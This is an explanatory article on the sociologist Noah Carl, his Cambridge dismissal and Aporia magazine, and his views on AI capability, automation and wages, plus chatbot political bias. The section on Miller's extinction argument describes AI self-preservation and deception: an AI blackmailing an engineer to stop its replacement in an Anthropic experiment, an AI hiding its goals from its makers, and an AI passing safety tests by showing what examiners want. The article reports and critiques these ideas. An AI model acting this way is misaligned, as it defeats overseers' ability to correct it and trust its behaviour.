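# Noah Carl on AI risk and AI's social effects

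## Noah Carl's career and where he publishes

Noah Carl is a British sociologist and writer who edits Aporia Magazine, a Substack publication on social science, philosophy and culture. He trained at Oxford and in 2018 won a research fellowship at St Edmund's College, Cambridge. The college dismissed him the next year after a public dispute over his work on race, crime and intelligence. He has since written outside universities on subjects including the war in Ukraine, immigration and artificial intelligence (AI).

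### Oxford and the survey research

Carl studied at Oxford, where he took a BA in human sciences, a course that combines biology with the social sciences, and then a master's and a doctorate in sociology. His 2017 doctoral thesis, *Cognitive ability and socio-political beliefs and attitudes*, examines how people's mental ability relates to what they think about politics and society. Research of this kind usually starts from a large survey whose respondents gave their opinions and took a short test, often of vocabulary or reasoning. The researcher checks whether high scorers answer differently from low scorers of similar age, income and education. Any difference is still only a correlation, because something the survey didn't measure, such as upbringing, may influence both the score and the opinion.

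Several of his early findings reached the newspapers. In 2014 he reported that more intelligent people tend to trust others more. Later he found that Brexit supporters tended to prefer realist painting, while Remainers tended to prefer impressionism, and he studied why London's pubs were closing. He also wrote a study for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, which found that only a small share of British academics were conservative. He published in established journals such as *Intelligence* and the *British Journal of Sociology*.

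He also wrote a good deal for OpenPsych, an online publisher of papers on intelligence, race and crime. *Former Nuffield fellow Noah Carl expelled from Cambridge*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, describes OpenPsych as non-peer-reviewed and ranks Carl as its second most prolific contributor. He did much of the work that later led to him losing his Cambridge post while at Nuffield College, Oxford. Students there complained about it, but Nuffield took no formal action.

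### The dispute at St Edmund's College

Carl's post at St Edmund's was the three-year Toby Jackman Newton Trust Research Fellowship. According to Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, the trouble over it started in late November 2018, when a St Edmund's student at an academic conference mentioned the college and someone replied that it was the one with "the eugenics researcher". Students took the matter to the college and went public when they found it slow to act.

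In December hundreds of academics signed an open letter against the appointment. They called Carl's work "ethically suspect and methodologically flawed" and wrote that the Cambridge name was lending legitimacy to "racist pseudoscience". Carl puts the number of academics at 586. Varsity counts more than 1,400 signatories, including students.

The critics objected to Carl's writing and his associations. In a report for the Independent, *Cambridge university college sacks academic over links to far-right extremists*, Busby (2019) mentions a paper in which Carl argued that British stereotypes about the criminality of certain immigrant groups were "reasonably accurate". Cherwell also mentions two OpenPsych articles on whether terrorism rises with the size of a country's Muslim population, for which Carl used data from a website the newspaper calls Islamophobic. He had also spoken at the London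 Conference on Intelligence, a small gathering whose speakers discussed intelligence and, according to its critics, promoted eugenics, the idea of improving a population by influencing who has children. It met at University College London at least three times between 2014 and 2017. The university later denounced it and said the organisers had never sought its approval. Busby could not establish what Carl had said there. Carl maintained that the press had "widely mischaracterised" the event.

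The college opened two inquiries. According to Bullock (2018), in *Statement from the Master regarding complaints and recent media coverage*, the complaints about Carl would go through the college's internal staff procedures, while outsiders would examine his appointment because senior officers of the college had been involved in it. Sir Patrick Elias, a retired judge, led the inquiry into the appointment.

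Matthew Bullock, the Master, announced the results at the end of April 2019. The panel that examined Carl's research found that a body of his work "did not comply with established criteria for research ethics and integrity". It considered the scholarship too poor to be protected by academic freedom. The panel also found that he had worked with people "known to hold extremist views", and saw a serious risk that the college would become a platform for inciting racial or religious hatred. The governing body ended the fellowship, and Bullock apologised "unreservedly" to the college's members. Elias rejected the complaint that the college had acted improperly in appointing Carl, because its rules had limited the selectors to what candidates submitted.

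A smaller part of the dispute is whether Carl should have told the college more. Varsity reported that a senior fellow had identified "potential failures of disclosure" about the conference and some of the papers. Spiked's *The lynch mobbing of Noah Carl* (2019), however, cites Elias for the point that Carl had no duty to mention such things unless someone asked. Both can be true, since a candidate may leave awkward items off an application without breaking any rule.

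Carl answered his critics in a long set of questions and answers on Medium. Quillette, an online magazine that campaigned for him throughout, quotes it at length in *Noah Carl* (2019). He began with the wording of the open letter, whose signatories had asked institutions to dissociate themselves from research that links race, genes, intelligence and criminality "in order to explain one by the other". The philosopher Jeff McMahan pointed out that this would seem to forbid explaining any part of anyone's intelligence by their genes. Carl agreed, and cited a 1996 report for the American Psychological Association that attributes a sizable part of the differences between individuals to genes. He wrote that he had never done original research into racial or population differences in intelligence. His one contribution was a paper on research ethics that argued against assuming it is right to stifle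 debate on taboo subjects. He thought it possible that genes play some part in group differences, and said that ruling this out in advance was "proof by assertion".

Carl's denial answers the open letter better than it answers the panel. The college objected to the quality and ethics of particular work and to his collaborators, and did not say that it had dismissed him for thinking that genes affect intelligence. His denial also does not cover the articles on terrorism and on immigrant crime, because they are not about group differences in intelligence.

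His defenders had stronger arguments about procedure. Young, a journalist writing in The Spectator, noted that Bullock's public statement did not identify the faulty papers or the criteria they had failed, and gave no details of the supposed extremists. Outsiders therefore could not check the verdict from the statement. Young also asked why work that Carl had done before taking up the post, and that had played no part in his appointment, should decide whether he kept it. He questioned whether the college would apply the same test to fellows who were not right of centre. The college said that it had known nothing of this work when it elected Carl, and that he had had a full chance to reply, in two sets of written submissions and in meetings with both inquiries.

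Quillette published comments supporting Carl from Jonathan Haidt, Cass Sunstein, Peter Singer and others, gathered more than 1,400 signatures for a counter-petition, and collected over 600 more from professors and lecturers after his dismissal. The Times discussed his research on a possible link between cousin marriage and electoral fraud in Britain's Pakistani and Bangladeshi communities, and argued in an editorial that testing for such a link was a proper job for a social scientist. Neither this support nor the 586 academic signatures against him show whether the disputed papers were sound.

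In June 2019 Carl began raising money to sue. Varsity reported that by September he had raised more than $100,000 from over 1,200 donations. It also reported that Conner Douglass, a developer who had provided similar services to white nationalists including Richard Spencer, had created the company handling the appeal. Carl told Cherwell that he had no connection to Douglass's other clients. St Edmund’s College (2021) stated in *St Edmund’s Announcement* on 3 March that the parties had settled "without any admission of liability", that Carl had withdrawn his employment tribunal claim and that the terms were confidential.

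### Independent writing and the move to Aporia

By then Carl was becoming a commentator. He wrote for UnHerd, a British opinion site, and often for The Daily Sceptic, which Toby Young, who had defended him in The Spectator, had founded to oppose Covid lockdowns. There he criticised Britain's lockdowns and supported the Great Barrington Declaration, an October 2020 statement whose signatories wanted to shield the vulnerable and let everyone else live normally. In October 2021 he became a director of the company that publishes the site. Critics accuse The Daily Sceptic of spreading misinformation about vaccines and climate change.

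Carl also had his own newsletter, *Noah's Newsletter*. In the spring and summer of 2023 he wrote there about deaths in Ukraine, Chinese strategy in the war, open borders, gun violence, and race and IQ. No title from those months mentions AI. On 5 July he told subscribers that he had "big news", and on 19 July he sent them his first article as an Aporia staff member. The posts stopped that September.

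Before Carl joined Aporia, he messaged its podcast host out of the blue to suggest a conversation, which left the host an hour or two to prepare, according to the host's note to the episode. The magazine began as a blog named Ideas Sleep Furiously. Its founder, Archer, wrote when he stepped down in August 2024 that other writers had started sending him articles at the end of 2022. By March 2023 he had renamed the blog Aporia and taken on the psychologists Bo Winegard and Diana Fleischman. Carl joined in July. When Archer left, he put the readership at almost 14,000 and said that Winegard and Carl had largely run the magazine for about six months. Winegard became editor-in-chief.

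Archer did not mention in that farewell that he had sold the magazine. Two months later, HOPE not hate, a British group that campaigns against the far right, revealed the sale in *Race Science Inc*, which was based on an undercover operation. The group's reporter had posed as a wealthy investor and spent months talking to Archer, whose real name, the group says, is Matthew Frost. Archer told the reporter that he had sold Aporia to Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish writer on race and intelligence. The magazine was part of the Human Diversity Foundation, a company Kirkegaard had set up in Wyoming in November 2022.

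HOPE not hate presents the company as the successor to the Pioneer Fund, an American body that had early ties to Nazi Germany and funded research into race and intelligence for decades. The group says Andrew Conru, the American entrepreneur behind the dating site Adult Friend Finder, gave the company $1.3 million. Conru said before publication that he would cut his ties with the company. Frost said he had left Aporia and had no further affiliation with the company. The report lists Kirkegaard, Frost and a German activist named Erik Ahrens as the company's three leaders, and Carl as the magazine's editor.

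HOPE not hate opposes the people it infiltrated, and Frost had reason to exaggerate the size of the enterprise because he wanted money from the man he was talking to. His larger claims about influence in Westminster and Washington should therefore be treated with caution. These concerns matter less for the ownership, since a seller gains little by inventing a sale, and the reporter also saw the company's slides. In September 2025, The Spectator alleged that the undercover journalist, Harry Shukman, had used a fake passport. Power (2025) retracted the allegation in *An apology to Hope Not Hate and Harry Shukman* but continued to question the ethics of the method. Neither complaint concerns what Frost said on camera. The company changed its name in April 2025, and *Polygenic Scores*, HOPE not hate's entry on it under the new name, still describes Kirkegaard as in charge.

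The magazine's editors have replied to their critics more than once, mostly about the label "scientific racism". When the Guardian reported in January 2024 that the American activist Christopher Rufo had been promoting Aporia, Winegard responded with a question that The Daily Beast repeated: "Is Charles Darwin's 'The Descent of Man' scientific racism?" That autumn the Guardian ran an exposé of "race science" and a podcast about it with the geneticist Adam Rutherford. In *Scientific racism*, Carl and Winegard (2024) responded to Rutherford's remarks one by one. They called the term a bad-faith tactic and described the views it covers as "perfectly reasonable". They granted that some scientists had drawn up racial hierarchies to justify slavery and colonialism, but denied that racism today descends from those scientists, arguing that people have always been hostile to strangers. The two editors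 later discussed the coverage with Khan, a geneticist who hosts the podcast *Unsupervised Learning*. Winegard complained to him that journalists had confused who did what and mixed up the editors' past and present associations.

Carl is still at *Aporia*. Khan introduced him as its managing editor, and the HOPE not hate entry, which dates from December 2025 or later, lists him as editor and podcast co-host. He also makes videos for the magazine, including "Will humans thrive in the AI era?" from December 2025. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists his essay on AI, "The Coming Dystopia", among *Aporia*'s recent issues. He opens the essay with the dangers that critics of AI usually raise, starting with the possibility that it could take over the world and kill everyone.

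An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who worry about an AI takeover mostly have in mind a superintelligence whose alignment has failed and that nobody can stop.

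## Catastrophic risk, public opinion and policy

Carl has argued that AI is far more capable than its doubters admit, and he has debated two authors who hold that it can never match a human mind. He has written much less about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, though he mentions extinction at the start of "The Coming Dystopia". No known piece by him gives a probability of catastrophe, uses a poll about AI risk, or takes a side on regulation or a pause in development.

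An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which gave Carl an early occasion to address catastrophic AI risk. A newsletter post he published that May, "Why is the US trying to end the world?", was about the conflict with Russia, not AI.

### The evidence on what AI can do

In *Yes, you're going to be replaced*, an Aporia essay of 26 January, Carl (2025) complains of "an immense amount of cope about AI", especially among conservatives. By cope he means defending a position one should have abandoned. Some people cope by insisting that AI can't do very much, while others accept that it can but expect its effects on society to be largely or wholly good. The essay is mainly about jobs, but the experiments he lists against those who doubt AI's abilities are also his main known evidence on whether AI could become powerful enough to threaten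 anyone.

Several of these studies measure how well AI can pass for a person. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had AI play games that economists use to study fairness and cooperation. In one, the Ultimatum Game, a player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The best system behaved like the average person in a large international sample. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the Turing test, in which people chatted for five minutes and then judged whether they had been talking to a human. The judges took the best AI for a human 54% of the time and an obsolete program 22% of the time. They recognised real humans as human only 67% of the time. Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI-written answers to an online psychology exam at a British university. The markers missed 94% of the AI submissions and gave them grades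 half a grade boundary higher than the students'.

Other studies tested creativity. Erik Guzik and colleagues gave AI the Torrance Tests, a standard set of exercises in producing ideas, and it scored in the top 1% for originality and for the number of ideas. Karan Girotra and colleagues collected two hundred product ideas from MBA students at Wharton and two hundred from AI. Judges who did not know the purpose of the study rated the ideas, and 35 of the 40 highest-rated came from the AI. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that non-experts could not reliably tell AI poems from those of well-known poets, and rated the AI's as more beautiful. That result may be due as much to the readers' lack of training as to the quality of the poems.

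Carl also cites studies comparing AI with professionals. Lauren Martin and colleagues found that the best AI reviewed legal contracts as accurately as lawyers from the US and New Zealand, and far faster and more cheaply. John Ayers and colleagues collected 195 exchanges in which a physician had answered a member of the public online, then put the same questions to AI. Other physicians, who did not know which answer was which, preferred the AI's 79% of the time and found it more empathetic. The comparison probably favours AI, since a doctor answering strangers online has little reason to spend long on each reply. The study also did not measure whether any patient got better.

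Every study in this list reports a success for AI, and a sceptic could have listed failures from the same years. This only slightly weakens Carl's argument, because he is disputing the claim that AI can't do very much, and a few good counterexamples are enough to refute that claim.

The mathematics result is the most relevant to catastrophic risk, because superintelligence means outperforming the best people, and most of the other studies compared AI with students, laypeople or the average person. Carl reports that an AI had recently solved 25% of a set of problems that take specialists hours or even days. Only a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that these problems would "resist AIs for several years at least", partly because there was almost no relevant material to train on. The same system reached the 99th percentile of human programmers in competitive coding.

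Carl was right that AI was becoming more capable. In July 2025, six months after his essay, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. These results do not settle whether AI is dangerous, because a test of ability does not show how a system would use that ability.

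### The debate with Landgrebe and Smith

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company in Cologne, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think the worry about an AI takeover rests on a mistake. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, published in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability in all domains, is impossible. If they are right, superintelligence is impossible too, and the takeover scenario can't begin.

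They regard the brain and nervous system as a complex system in the strict sense that nobody can describe its behaviour mathematically well enough to reproduce it. Human intelligence is something this system does, and it developed in and for an equally complex world. They argue that because computers can only run mathematical models, no computer can emulate the human mind and engineers can never build AGI.

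Landgrebe makes part of the case using thermodynamics. According to the *Show Notes for Episode 3* of a podcast he appeared on, he holds that their history and irreversible processes shape minds and other living systems. A language model picks up surface regularities in text and can write persuasively, but he thinks it does not grasp meaning in open-ended situations. He grants that AI engineers are technical experts but thinks many are naïve about what they have built.

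In Aporia's *Debate*, subtitled *Can Intelligence Be Engineered?*, Carl and Emil Kirkegaard, whose company owns the magazine, argued against the two authors. The discussion lasted about an hour and covered the Turing test, creativity, the limits of machine learning, the evolution of intelligence from bacteria to social mammals and, near the end, thermodynamics. The published outline lists these subjects but not who argued what, so the January essay remains the better guide to Carl's position. The essay gives evidence that directly contradicts any claim that AI cannot produce new ideas or hold a convincing conversation.

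Rapaport (2023), who works at the same university as Smith, objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows only a practical impossibility, given the mathematics people use today. It does not show a logical impossibility or rule out that someone will develop a different kind of theory. A neural network on a digital computer is also not the only conceivable way to build an artificial mind.

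Landgrebe and Smith's argument has a more basic gap. Even if a computer can't reproduce the brain, it might still match what the brain does. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without modelling a grandmaster's neurons. Evolution produced human intelligence without equations, and training a neural network resembles evolution in that engineers set up a process that rewards good results but do not design the resulting abilities. This difference between explicit and implicit engineering was one of the early topics in the Aporia debate. To close the gap, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that only something very like a brain can do the things that matter.

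In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, a 2024 reply to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith make a different argument. They deny that language models have any sort of intelligence, because the models do not understand the texts they receive or produce and "merely compute the most likely symbol output sequence". This position could be held whatever the results of the experiments on Carl's list, since a machine might write a prize-winning poem or prove a theorem without understanding anything.

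But the reply is much less reassuring than the book's subtitle. A program that understands nothing can still find a flaw in a bank's software, and its lack of understanding would not protect the bank's customers. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics and code have fixed rules by which a machine can check its work, whereas ruling the world would mean coping with situations that have no such rules. That is a weaker claim than saying machines can never rule the world, and further progress in AI could prove it wrong.

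### Miller's case for extinction

Aporia also published the opposite view in 2025. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, Miller, an economist at Smith College, describes himself as a "doomer". He thinks that creating an AI significantly smarter than people, without first learning to align it, would probably lead to human extinction or something worse, but he doesn't give a numerical probability.

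Miller's argument starts from our ignorance of modern AI systems' preferences. These emerge as a system learns from huge amounts of data, rather than being programmed line by line, and nobody can yet identify them reliably by examining the system's internals. Miller cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on the urgency of fixing this. He compares humanity to the Aztecs when Cortés arrived, arguing that Spanish guns would have been a blessing to them if the Spanish had shared their religion and accepted their king.

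Miller thinks that testing the system's behaviour does not solve the problem, because a clever AI will know what its examiners hope to see. Its good behaviour therefore proves less as it gets better at appearing safe. He calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who divides his realm according to how well his daughters flatter him. Lear also forgot that a daughter might treat him differently once she had power over him.

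So far this shows only that an AI's values might be bad. To get from there to extinction, Miller relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reason to pursue certain other goals along the way. An AI that wants to write poetry and one that wants to make paperclips would both do better with more resources, greater abilities and a guarantee that nobody will switch them off. This is why Miller is so confident about how an AI would behave, even though he says no one can predict its values. It could be a threat without hating anyone, because people would be living on top of resources it could use.

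Miller's argument depends on this step, which is also its most ambitious claim. Resources are useful for nearly any goal, but it does not follow that every intelligent agent will "inevitably" try to take them, let alone without limit. An AI might have a modest goal that it can finish, or care about staying within the law as well as about its task. Miller's argument holds only if training cannot reliably produce such an AI, and that is still an open question.

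He offers one experiment in support. Anthropic had its AI play an office assistant at a fictional firm and let it read the firm's emails. The emails revealed that the firm would soon replace the AI and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The AI often tried to stop the replacement by threatening to expose the affair, and a model from OpenAI did something similar. Because the experimenters had supplied both the threat of replacement and the means of blackmail, the result shows what such models can do under pressure, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

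Miller thinks extinction might not be the worst outcome. He imagines developers who want an AI to make people happy and reward it during training whenever people smile. The AI comes to want smiles. By the time it is clever enough to know that smiles are not the same as happiness, the goal has stuck, so it pretends to agree with its makers until it is strong enough to wire everyone's face into a permanent grin. To explain why it would knowingly defy its makers, he points out that evolution "intended" people to spread their genes, yet they willingly use contraception. One weakness in the parallel is that developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a model and retrain it. Miller would have to reply that the AI's pretence would fool them, which brings the argument back to King Lear.

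### Policy and competition between states

Miller says he opposes AI progress, but he proposes no law, treaty or pause. He writes about how expectations of AI are already changing people's behavior, including his own. He had a stroke at 57, caused by a cluster of fragile blood vessels deep in his brain. He is inclined to turn down radiation treatment because he expects that within a few years AI will either have killed everyone or have made much safer treatments possible.

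He thinks states reason the same way, with worse results. He argues that if governments believe AI is controllable and will give absolute dominance to whoever has it, a war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, becomes rational. Believing that AI is safe could therefore be more dangerous than fearing it. This argument depends on leaders expecting the winner of the war to gain that dominance, but a war might equally destroy the factories and leave both sides with less.

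Carl has no known statement on any of this. The nearest he comes to policy is a podcast of 23 February 2025, Aporia's *Yes, you're going to be replaced*, in which he and Bo Winegard criticised a speech that the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, had just given at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and promised that AI would make workers more productive and would never replace them. The promise to workers is the most likely target of the criticism, because it contradicts the episode's title. Carl could reject that promise and still share Vance's dislike of regulation, so the criticism alone does not show his view on regulation.

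## Work, human purpose and the politics of chatbots

Carl expects AI to replace people at work, and he doesn't think its effects on society will be mostly good. His pessimism about society is harder to defend than his prediction about jobs. In *Yes, you're going to be replaced*, Carl accuses both AI's doubters and its optimists of "cope", which is fair only if they are refusing to accept something already settled. The experiments in the essay's free opening justify the charge against people who deny that AI is capable, but they can't justify it against people who accept this and expect AI to make life better, because that expectation is a forecast about wages, prices and how people will spend their time.

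In their February 2025 podcast about the essay, Carl and Winegard discussed the threat to white-collar jobs and spent nearly twelve minutes comparing AI with earlier technologies. That comparison is the best reason to doubt Carl, because machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, yet average wages have risen.

### What a cheaper machine does to a wage

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a legal clerk handles ten cases a week. On each, she spends two hours reading contracts and two hours talking to the client, who pays £80, so she earns £800 for a forty-hour week. Then someone sells a program that does the whole job equally well for £2 a case. No client will now pay her more than that, so she can still work forty hours a week but will earn only £20.

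Suppose instead that the program only reads contracts, at £1 a case, and clients still want to talk to a person. The clerk has time for twenty cases a week. If the fee drops to £60 and the lower price attracts enough clients to fill her week, she makes £1,180 after paying for the program. If no extra clients come, half the clerks can do all the work and the other half lose their jobs. A lot therefore depends on whether the program can do the whole job and how many more clients come when the price falls.

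Most economists expect automation to create at least as much work as it destroys. A 2026 New York Times opinion piece, *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, cites VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet. It came out in 1979 and did in minutes what had taken teams of accountants days. The number of accountants quadrupled over the next forty years, although people had predicted mass unemployment for bookkeepers.

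The example is less comforting for the bookkeepers, who could not all become accountants. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two groups of office workers whose tasks mostly followed explicit rules that programmers can turn into software. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32%, while the wages of those who remained rose by 39%. The wages of inventory clerks, who checked stock, kept records and worked out prices, fell by 13%, while their numbers grew by 175%. Multiplying employment by wages gives a rough estimate of each group's total earnings, which fell by about 5% for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks.

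The difference comes from expertise. When computers take over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people can do it and they earn more. When computers take over the difficult parts, almost anyone can do the rest. Autor (2024) had earlier illustrated this with air traffic controllers, most of whom could fill in as crossing guards in an emergency, though a crossing guard could not fill in for them. He also points out that many of today's best-paid jobs, such as software engineer and oncologist, did not exist until an invention or social change created a need for them.

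Autor's view allows for a bleak outcome even if nearly everyone has a job. Noema's *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, an article on his ideas, describes a service sector of care workers, janitors, security guards and food workers whose jobs AI can neither take over nor make much more productive. Because many people can do these jobs, competition for them would push pay down further. The sector already accounts for four in five jobs created in the United States. A solicitor who loses her work to AI and becomes a security guard will not appear in the unemployment figures, even though she has lost her profession.

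### If a machine can do every job

Two days before Carl's essay came out, Barnett (2025) published a much stronger version of the case for replacement. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* considers a technology that can stand in for human workers at every task, including physical work and any new tasks that might arise later. If such a technology existed, the economists could no longer count on new kinds of work to employ people who lose their old jobs.

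Barnett starts with a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the amount of labour and K is the amount of capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to no more than 1. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output, which is

wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

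Because a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the wage falls if labour grows while everything else stays the same. For this purpose, an AI that can do any job is another worker. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a is 0.6, b is 0.4 and AI multiplies the labour supply by ten. Wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, they return to where they started.

Barnett thinks capital might not keep up with computing power. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would require long planning and a slow permit process. But he acknowledges that AI could help to build factories and do the research that makes everyone more productive.

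His argument about the long run therefore depends on land, energy and other things that no investment can increase. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. When labour and capital both grow tenfold on the same land, wages fall by about 21%, and technology has to improve by about 26% to make up the loss. Before the Industrial Revolution, technology improved too slowly to make up for populations growing while farmland did not, so wages kept sinking back to what people needed to survive. Innovation has outpaced population growth since then, and Barnett thinks it could keep raising wages for many years after AI can do every job.

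He does not think it can do so forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would end up about 10¹²⁹ times as high as today, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, more AI workers mean lower wages. Human wages once had a floor, because workers who could not afford food died and the shortage of labour pushed pay up again. AI workers need energy but no food, so they could keep working at wages that would starve a person. Their owners might even outbid farmers for land.

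Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if one party is better at everything, both gain by trading if each specialises in what it gives up least to produce. On this view, people would always have work, however good the machines became. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't guarantee any particular wage, so the clerk could have work and still earn only £20 a week.

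Barnett puts the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The 20-year figure is harder to justify. He believes technology is still far from its physical limits, so those limits can't do much to lower wages by 2045. A crash that soon would require both an AI that can do everything and a shortage of capital that this AI does not relieve.

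Nothing of this kind was visible in employment by the spring of 2026, although technology companies including Coinbase, Meta and Cisco had announced layoffs that many people took as a preview of what awaited other office workers. In May, MIT Technology Review examined the economic research on whether AI had begun to take over white-collar work and concluded, in a passage Ingram quotes on his website, "The short answer is: No." But in 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford had reported signs that AI was displacing people from entry-level jobs. Both findings can be right, since a firm can stop hiring juniors long before it dismisses anyone else.

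These findings are evidence against the view that mass replacement has already happened. They don't refute Carl, who predicts it in his title without giving a date. The lack of a date makes his prediction hard to disprove, and so less useful than Barnett's, which the wage figures for 2045 could show to be wrong.

### Thriving without a job

People could live well even if Barnett is right. Barnett distinguishes wages from well-being and notes that people might live on dividends, government payments or charity. Shareholders in the companies that run the machines could be rich without working. People who own nothing would depend on taxpayers or donors, and could not pressure them by striking because nobody would need their labour.

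Carl titled a video for Aporia, released on 3 December 2025, "Will humans thrive in the AI era?" Answering that question requires predicting how much paid work will be left and who will receive the income from the work AI takes over, and also deciding what a good life is. Two people might agree on every economic forecast and still disagree about whether a man who lives comfortably on a state income, and whom nobody needs for anything, is thriving. In their podcast, Carl and Winegard went straight from the labour market to GDP, happiness and life satisfaction, which suggests that Carl does not treat a bigger economy as proof of a better life. The title of his essay "The Coming Dystopia" also suggests this. He has no known proposal for how to share out the income from AI or what might give people a purpose in place of work.

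The podcast also discusses chess. Computers have been better than the best human players for decades, but people still enjoy playing chess and watching others play it, so an activity can evidently be worth doing even when a machine does it better. However, very few players earn a living from the game, and most people who lost their jobs to AI could not expect to support themselves with a hobby. Work also gives many people the knowledge that someone else depends on them, which a game of chess against a stranger does not.

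The economist Alex Imas is more hopeful. The New York Times article cites him for the idea that people will pay for human work because it is human. Home espresso machines are everywhere, yet there are more coffee shops and baristas than ever, because cheap coffee at home made people value going out for it. Imas thinks such a good means something to people because it is scarce. This is also an answer to Barnett. His argument requires machines that can replace people at every task, but no machine can fully replace the person behind the counter if customers want a human there.

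How much this helps depends on the jobs. Plenty of people can learn to make coffee, so the competition that Noema's article describes among care workers and security guards would also hold down baristas' pay. Working in a coffee shop might keep a former lawyer busy and give her company, but it would probably not restore her income or standing.

Carl and Winegard spent roughly the last twenty minutes of the podcast discussing chatbots in human relationships, including their possible dangers. This was more Winegard's subject than Carl's, since Winegard had just written an essay called "Counterfeit people are here to replace you". People choose chatbot companions for themselves, whereas an employer can replace a worker against her wishes. A critic of chatbot companions therefore has to explain why people would choose something that is bad for them, or show that their choice harms their friends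 and partners. Neither argument depends on future AI capabilities, because people already talk to chatbots for company.

### Political bias in chatbots

A chatbot that millions of people consult might also influence their politics. Carl is not known to have written about this, although it is close to his doctoral work on political attitudes. Researchers have tested chatbots for political bias using opinion surveys designed for people, but they disagree about whether the method works on chatbots.

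The best-known attempt came in 2023 from a team in Britain and Brazil led by Fabio Motoki. The University of East Anglia, where he works, announced that ChatGPT had a "significant and systemic left-wing bias" and that its answers favoured the Democrats in the United States, Labour in Britain and President Lula in Brazil. The researchers gave the model 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and told it to pick one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In the same prompt, they asked which answers an average Democrat and an average Republican would pick. They ran the questions many times to reduce the effect of chance, and checked which of the two the model's own answers resembled.

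Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, criticized the study in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They objected that the team had tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, instead of ChatGPT. The team had also tried text-davinci-002, which OpenAI used in ChatGPT for the first few months. When Narayanan and Kapoor put the 62 statements to ChatGPT itself, the version running on GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered only five directly. The free version, running on GPT-3.5, declined 33 and answered 24.

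The wording of the request made a large difference. When Narayanan and Kapoor insisted on a multiple-choice answer, both versions answered directly about 80% of the time, but few users question a chatbot this way. The East Anglia team had also put dozens of statements into one prompt, so earlier answers could affect later ones, and had relied on the model's portrayal of Democrats' and Republicans' views.

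Colin Fraser found an even more damaging problem. When he reversed the order in which the prompt asked about Democrats and Republicans, the model's stated opinions agreed with the Republicans most of the time, which suggests that they didn't reflect stable political views. The result doesn't show that ChatGPT is neutral, and AI as Normal Technology accepts that it may well express liberal views to its users. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bias matters most in ordinary conversation, where a chatbot might nudge people without stating any opinion, and that only the companies have the records that would reveal it.

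Later work has dealt with part of the criticism. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) studied the paid version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4, so the objection about testing the wrong product does not apply to their study. Evidence of a lean to the left also extends beyond one team's questionnaire. According to Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, recent studies have found a consistent liberal orientation in the ethical and political answers of most commercial language models, though the causes remain unclear.

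People still disagree about how strongly chatbots lean left. The Washington Post tested leading chatbots and reported a large left-wing bias, but *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejected the newspaper's method. A commenter there said any such test would have trouble interpreting a chatbot that scores exactly in the middle. The chatbot might draw on a wide range of views that happen to balance, or it might take the middle position every time, even on questions where one side is right.

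Users can change a chatbot's politics more easily than a newspaper's. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a standing instruction to answer as a Republican or a Democrat may be enough. The drawback, they acknowledge, is that people would mostly choose the side they are already on.
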